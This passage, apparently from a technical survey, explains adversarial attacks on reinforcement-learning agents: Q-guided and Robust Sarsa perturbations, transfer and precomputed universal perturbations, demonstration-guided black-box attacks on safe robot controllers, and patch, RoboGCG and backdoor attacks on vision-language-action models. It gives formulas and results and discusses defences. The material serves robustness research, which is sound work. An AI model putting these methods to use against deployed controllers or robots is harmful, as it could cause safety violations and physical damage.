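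Double DQN reduces this bias by choosing the action with the current network and valuing it with the frozen copy. Suppose the frozen copy estimates the two equal actions at 11 and 9, and the current network estimates them at 9.5 and 10.5. An ordinary DQN uses the frozen copy's maximum, 11. Double DQN picks the second action, which the current network rates higher, and uses the frozen copy's estimate for it, 9. That estimate is still wrong, but the errors are no longer all overestimates. The frozen copy is an earlier version of the same network, so the two share some errors, and van Hasselt and colleagues note that Double DQN does not fully separate choosing the action from valuing it.

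"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" trained DQN and Double DQN on Atari games with six random seeds and compared their predicted values with the discounted returns the finished agents earned. In the six games plotted, DQN's predictions ended well above the true values. The excess was extreme in two of them, and scores fell when the overestimation began. Double DQN's predictions were much closer to the true values, and its training was more stable.

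If every Q-value is too high by the same amount, the ranking of actions stays the same. Van Hasselt and colleagues expect the errors to differ between states and actions in practice, and these differences spread because each training target builds on earlier estimates. In a small simulation, they gave ten actions identical true values and fitted a curve to each action's values at a different set of sample states. Even curves that passed through every sample were wrong between samples, so some actions appeared better than others.

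The Atari comparison measures the accuracy of only the highest Q-value in each state, because that is the value of the action the agent takes. It doesn't test whether the Q-values rank the worst actions correctly, which matters most to an attacker. A Double DQN could predict its own return well and still rank those actions in the wrong order.

### Testing the lower ranks

Korkmaz (2021), in *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*, tested Q-values below the top rank. The experiment made an agent take its second-ranked action in a growing share of the states it visited, with no perturbation of the observations, and recorded the effect on the score. The performance drop is

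( normal score − score with changed actions ) / ( normal score − lowest possible score )

If an agent normally scores 1,000 in a game with a minimum score of 0, and scores 450 with the changed actions, the drop is 0.55. If the second-ranked action really is second best, taking it should lower the score relatively little.

Korkmaz compared ordinary Double DQNs with networks trained adversarially using Zhang and colleagues' SA-DQN method, averaging over ten episodes. The SA-DQN agents lost more from the same change. On BankHeist, the ordinary agent's drop never exceeded 0.55, even when the change applied to a large share of states. The paper reports the other results only as curves. Korkmaz concludes that ordinary training gives better estimates for non-optimal actions.

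The form of SA-DQN's penalty makes this plausible. For each training state s, with preferred action a*, the penalty is

max( the highest value of Q(ŝ,a) − Q(ŝ,a*) over all ŝ in B(s) and all a other than a*, −c )

The penalty stops falling once the preferred action's Q-value exceeds every other action's by at least c on every allowed observation. It pushes down the highest Q-value among the other actions, regardless of that action's true value. Korkmaz suggests that adversarial training puts more weight on protecting the top action than on learning accurate values, and that this may also lead to overestimated Q-values.

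However, the experiment measures accuracy only indirectly, because it never compares a Q-value with the return that follows. A large drop can mean that the network ranked the wrong action second, but it can also mean that the true second-best action is much worse than the best one in the states this agent visits. Some games, such as Pong, also have two buttons that produce the same move. An agent whose second choice duplicates its first then loses nothing, whatever its other Q-values are.

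The published results also cover only the second-ranked action, while a Q-guided attack uses the lowest-ranked one. The Q-values could be right about the worst action even if they put the second and third in the wrong order. A test relevant to attackers would force the agent to take each action in turn from the same saved states and check whether the lowest-ranked one leads to the lowest return.

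### What an error costs the attacker

The attacker forces the action with the lowest estimated value. An error in the ranking reduces the damage by the difference between the true value of that action and the true value of the worst one. The table shows this difference for the four actions from the start of the section, which are worth 10, 8, 3 and 0.

| Error | Estimates for A, B, C and D | Action forced | Return lost |
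|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 8, 3, 0 | D | 10 |
| All too high by 5 | 15, 13, 8, 5 | D | 10 |
| All doubled | 20, 16, 6, 0 | D | 10 |
| C and D swapped | 10, 8, 0, 3 | C | 7 |
| B far too low | 10, −1, 3, 0 | B | 2 |

The victim takes A in every row, so its normal score can't be used to tell which row applies. Overestimating all the Q-values by the same amount doesn't hurt the attacker. Changing their scale doesn't either, unless the attacker uses a fixed threshold to decide when to attack.

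An attacker who scores candidate perturbations needs less of the action ranking to be correct. If the perturbations can produce only actions A, B or C, it doesn't matter where the network ranks action D.

With continuous actions, the attacker follows the slope of the critic's value estimate with respect to the action. A critic can estimate the value of the victim's usual action correctly but have the wrong slope around it, so the size of its errors on nearby actions can still affect the attack.

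### Robust Sarsa

Zhang and colleagues designed the Robust Sarsa attack to work without the critic from training. That critic may be inaccurate, and for methods such as PPO it estimates only state values. An attacker also may not have it, because the victim doesn't use it to act. Since the victim's policy is fixed, an attacker can learn a new Q-function for that policy by watching the victim act.

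Sarsa is a standard learning method named after the five items it uses: a state, an action, a reward, the next state and the next action. For each recorded transition, the attacker minimises the sum of two terms:

[ r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]² + λ · max over â in B(a) of [ Q(s,â) − Q(s,a) ]²

The first term fits Q to the victim's play. It uses the action a′ that the victim took next instead of a maximum over actions, which avoids the overestimation that a maximum causes. The second term penalises sharp changes in Q when the action changes slightly. B(a) is a small set of actions around a, for example those within 0.05 of it when actions run from 0 to 1.

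The second term helps because the recordings contain only actions the victim chose. Suppose the victim applies a force of 0.5 and the true value falls by 2 for every extra unit of force, so the attacker should push the force up. A network fitted only to forces near 0.5 might have a spurious slope of +20 there, which would lead the attacker to push the force down. Within a distance of 0.05, the spurious slope changes the value by 1 and the true slope by 0.1, so the squared penalty is a hundred times larger for the spurious slope. The penalty doesn't supply the true slope, though, and if λ is too large, Q becomes nearly flat and the attacker can't use it to decide which way to push the force.

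The attacker trains Q in rounds, each time running the victim, collecting a batch of transitions and updating the network, while B(a) grows from a single point to its full size. It computes an upper bound on the second term with the same general kind of bounds used to test which actions are reachable. It then uses the finished Q-function in the corrected critic attack, which evaluates Q at the true state. Zhang and colleagues tried several values of λ and kept the Q-function whose attack lowered the return most.

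The table shows average returns over 50 episodes for ordinarily trained policies. The "plain Sarsa" column leaves out the second term.

| Training method and task | No attack | Plain Sarsa | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 3,168 | 2,757 | 779 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 4,620 | 2,225 | 914 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 5,271 | 716 | 1,036 |
| DDPG, Ant | 1,487 | 700 | 336 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 3,302 | 1,362 | 606 |
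| DDPG, Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 |
| DDPG, Reacher | −4.4 | −24.1 | −21.7 |
| DDPG, Walker2d | 1,870 | 951 | 959 |

The second term made the attack clearly stronger in five of the eight cases. On Inverted Pendulum, plain Sarsa had no effect, while Robust Sarsa cut the return by 91%. The victim and the perturbation budget were the same, so the whole difference came from the quality of the Q-function guiding the attack. On Humanoid, plain Sarsa did more damage, so the penalty doesn't always help.

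Zhang and colleagues also tried to guard against an inaccurate Q-function by minimising a weighted sum of the learned Q-value and the loss of the untargeted MAD attack. This combination lowered the return further than Robust Sarsa alone on Hopper (to 734) and Humanoid (to 884), and about as far on Walker2d (to 927).

With Robust Sarsa, the attacker does not need the victim's critic but still needs the policy's weights, because it finds a perturbation by following the gradient from the observation through the policy to the action. The attacker also has to observe the victim's states, actions and rewards. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker who can alter the actions directly needs no gradients through the policy, because it can look for a nearby action with a low learned Q-value.

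### Perturbations from another policy

An attacker without the victim's weights can compute perturbations on its own policy. Huang and colleagues tested this on their Atari policies at two levels of knowledge. In the first, the attacker knows the training algorithm, its settings and the network architecture, but not the random starting weights. In the second, it doesn't know the algorithm or its settings either. At both levels, the attacker can train in the game. The researchers tested their best policies in every pairing of attacker and victim.

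Attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less about the target policy. Perturbations computed on another policy trained with the same algorithm did less damage than white-box ones, and perturbations from a policy trained with a different algorithm did even less. For most games, even these lowered the return significantly, especially at larger budgets. With L1 perturbations, which change a few pixels a lot, switching algorithms barely weakened the attack in most cases. A false ball in Pong would probably mislead any competent policy, whereas the effect of a faint pattern over the whole screen depends more on one network's weights.

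All of these perturbations were untargeted. Forcing a chosen action with a perturbation computed on another policy should be harder. Two good policies usually choose the same best action, so a perturbation that makes one less likely to choose it is likely to have the same effect on the other, and an untargeted attack succeeds whichever action replaces it. A targeted perturbation has to raise one particular action above all the others in a network that the attacker has never seen.

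Suppose the Q-values are again 1.0, 0.9 and 0.0, and a perturbation has half as much effect on the victim as on the attacker's own policy. An untargeted perturbation that raises the second action's Q-value by 0.4 relative to the first on the attacker's policy raises it by 0.2 on the victim, enough to close the gap of 0.1. A targeted perturbation that raises the third action's Q-value by 1.1 on the attacker's policy raises it by only 0.55 on the victim, too little to close the gap of 1.0. The attacker could use a larger perturbation, but the budget may not allow it, and the second action may then overtake the third.

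An attacker who cannot see the victim's Q-values may still be able to choose a harmful action, but lacks a reliable way to make the victim take it. The harm an action does depends on the environment and on what happens next, not on the victim's Q-values. An attacker who has trained a good DQN on the same game can therefore use that network's Q-values to pick the action, though they estimate the return under normal play afterwards.

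An attacker whose goal is unrelated to the victim's reward also needs guidance other than the victim's Q-values. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that a trained policy contains information about the best actions for its own goal, but not about which actions would lead to the attacker's. They trained a second policy with PPO to bring a simulated robot to a different destination. This policy alters the robot's actions, so the attacker doesn't have to predict how the victim will react to a false observation. The attacker still needs a working copy of the victim, or a substitute, to train against.

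Their attacker did better with less information in two tasks. In the first, a version that received only the victim's actions and the distance to the attacker's destination reached that destination 11.1 times per episode, while a version that also received the victim's sensor readings reached it 6.2 times. In the second, with a simulated car, the figures were 5.5 and 1.5. Results varied widely between training runs, and several attackers with the fuller information learned little.

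### Perturbations prepared in advance

Some attackers have the victim's weights beforehand but can't compute gradients or query the network during the attack. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, prepare a single perturbation that works in almost any state. The attacker:

1. records the states from one episode and copies the victim's network;
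2. keeps the states where the softmax probabilities of the Q-values have an above-average variance;
3. goes through these states and, whenever the current perturbation fails to change the action, adds the smallest extra change that does;
4. stops when the perturbation changes the action in a large enough share of the states, or after a set number of rounds.

The perturbation stays within an L-infinity bound. During the game, the attacker only has to add it to what the victim sees.

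On Breakout, Freeway and Pong, with three kinds of agent, attacks of this type removed up to 100% of the return at a bound of 0.01. They took 0.027 milliseconds per step, compared with about 1.8 for earlier attacks. A game at 60 frames a second leaves 16.7 milliseconds per frame, so the earlier attacks were already fast enough. The speedup matters more when the alternative searches over many iterations. At bounds of 0.05 or more, the perturbations also weakened agents trained with the method of Zhang and colleagues, and completely destroyed their performance on Pong.

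Q-values only help the attacker choose which states to practise on. The perturbation itself is untargeted, so it can't favour the worst action. Hussenot and colleagues' prepared masks can, because there is one for each action, but the attacker then needs a way to choose between them at every step. It could use its own DQN for this, and so use Q-values during the attack without access to the victim's.

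### Learning from recordings of safe behaviour

An attacker may have no access to the victim's network at any stage. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attack controllers using only 20 recorded episodes of safe operation and a matching environment to practise in, including its task rewards. They don't use the victim's weights, gradients or critics, and their only queries to the victim are the perturbed observations of the attack itself.

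The attacker trains three networks. The first is a policy that stands in for the victim. The second predicts the next observation from the current observation and an action. The third gives each observation a danger score, which replaces the critic. The score is trained towards −1 for observations from the recordings and +1 for observations from the stand-in policy. It is never trained on actual safety violations, so it measures only how far a situation departs from safe operation.

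To choose a perturbation δ for an observation o, the attacker takes 25 steps of PGD to maximise

danger( next( o, π(o + δ) ) )

where π is the attacker's policy and "next" is the predicted next observation. The false observation goes only to the policy, while the prediction starts from the true one. The method therefore separates the two in the same way as a correct Q-guided attack. It looks only one step ahead, however, whereas a critic estimates the total cost that follows.

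Fan and colleagues tested the attack on four simulated vehicle tasks and the driving simulator MetaDrive, over 50 episodes each. Episodes last up to 300 steps, or 1,001 in MetaDrive. The cost is the number of steps on which the victim breaks a safety rule, such as a speed limit or a boundary. The table gives the average cost at the largest budget in the main comparison.

| Task | Budget | Cost without attack | Cost under attack |
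|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.20 | 1.14 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | 0.20 | 0.10 | 256.62 |
| DroneCircle | 0.05 | 0.16 | 54.82 |
| DroneRun | 0.20 | 0.00 | 256.14 |
| MetaDrive | 0.007 | 0.01 | 11.93 |

The attack was tested in 15 conditions, with three budgets per task. It raised the cost more than random noise did in 12 of them, and less on CarRun at the smallest budget and on DroneRun at the two smaller ones. In 7 conditions, it also raised the cost more than both attacks of Liu and colleagues, which use the victim's own reward and cost critics. An attacker can therefore sometimes do without these critics, though in the other 8 conditions at least one critic-based attack did as well or better.

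The danger score contributed a lot to the result. Fan and colleagues replaced it with scores trained on shuffled labels and, for this comparison only, used the victim's gradients to find the perturbations. At a budget of 0.10, the average cost on DroneRun was 267 with the real score and 84 with the shuffled ones. On CarCircle, the averages were 101 and 53, respectively.

The attacker can use recordings of a policy other than the victim. When Fan and colleagues used recordings of a different safe policy for the same task, the median cost was 1.03 times the cost with the victim's own recordings. Withholding a controller's logs would give little protection if recordings of a similar controller are available. Adding noise to the recordings before release reduced the attack's effect in some conditions and increased it in others. Training the victim to keep its actions stable under perturbation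 worked better. One such method reduced the cost on CarCircle from 96.8 to 0.8, but this type of training also lowered the normal return on some tasks.

They also attacked a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs. Two untargeted attacks with the same access, which only tried to change the action as much as possible, made it leave in 4 of 10 and 6 of 15 runs. It never left the track under random noise (5 runs) or without an attack (20 runs). An attack that used the victim's critic succeeded in only 3 of 10 runs, but this critic estimated state values rather than Q-values, so the result is weak evidence about attacks that use Q-values. The attacker needs access to the robot's software, because the attack changes the numbers that the software extracts from the camera image, not the image itself.

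Fan and colleagues measured safety violations in their experiments and did not try to minimise the return. They also left open how well the attack works when the practice environment differs from the real one. For attackers who want a specific behaviour, they point to the BIA attack, which learns from demonstrations of that behaviour. The attacker doesn't need the victim's weights for BIA, but has to run the victim during training.

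### Policies that never had Q-values

Many robot policies learn by imitating recorded demonstrations and never estimate returns. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large network that takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and outputs a movement. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) describes a VLA in which one encoder turns the image into internal features, another does the same for the text, and the rest of the network turns both into commands for position, rotation and the gripper. An attacker who has every weight of a VLA trained by imitation still has no ranking of its actions by harm. If the model outputs a probability for each action, a low probability means only that the demonstrator was unlikely to take that action.

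Some attacks use a measure of disruption instead of Q-values. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents EDPA, which computes a patch that an attacker can place in the camera's view. The patch pushes the image's features as far as possible from those of the clean image and breaks their match with the instruction's features. EDPA requires no knowledge of the model's architecture or the robot arm. Like the MAD attack, it maximises a distance without accounting for what the robot will do as a result, but it measures that distance between features instead of actions. The paper's defence trains the image encoder to produce similar features with and without the patch.

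*Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) also perturbs image features, but uses the model's attention to concentrate the change on a few regions. Even with tight limits on the perturbation, performance nearly collapsed on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) presents a patch that targets how the model visually perceives the robot's body and is designed to transfer between models.

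Lacking Q-values may matter little to an attacker who only wants the task to fail. Picking up a cup takes a long series of accurate movements, and almost any sustained error will ruin it, much as blocking one action was enough in Freeway. But a failed task isn't always harmful, and a measure of disruption doesn't distinguish an arm that freezes from one that knocks over a kettle, because both fail to deliver the cup.

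RoboGCG lets an attacker specify a particular wrong movement. It adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that searches for text that makes a language model give a chosen output. According to *AttackVLA* (2025), which compares attacks on these models, RoboGCG can produce specific wrong behaviours, but most existing attacks only stop the robot from completing its task or leave it motionless. Steering a VLA through a long sequence of actions chosen by the attacker remained largely unexplored. *AttackVLA* also covers backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with training so that a visual trigger, such as a basketball in the scene, later causes the wrong behaviour. Backdoor attacks change the model's weights, so they are not among the attacks on fixed policies considered here.

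An attacker could in principle add value estimates to an imitation-trained policy. Robust Sarsa needs only recorded play with rewards, and the attacker could define a reward for the outcome they want, such as the distance between the gripper and the kettle. They would then need enough recordings to learn from, including movements near the harmful ones, and recordings are expensive to collect on a real robot. Fan and colleagues propose VLAs as a setting for future work on their demonstration-based attack, which would replace the reward with examples of safe behaviour.
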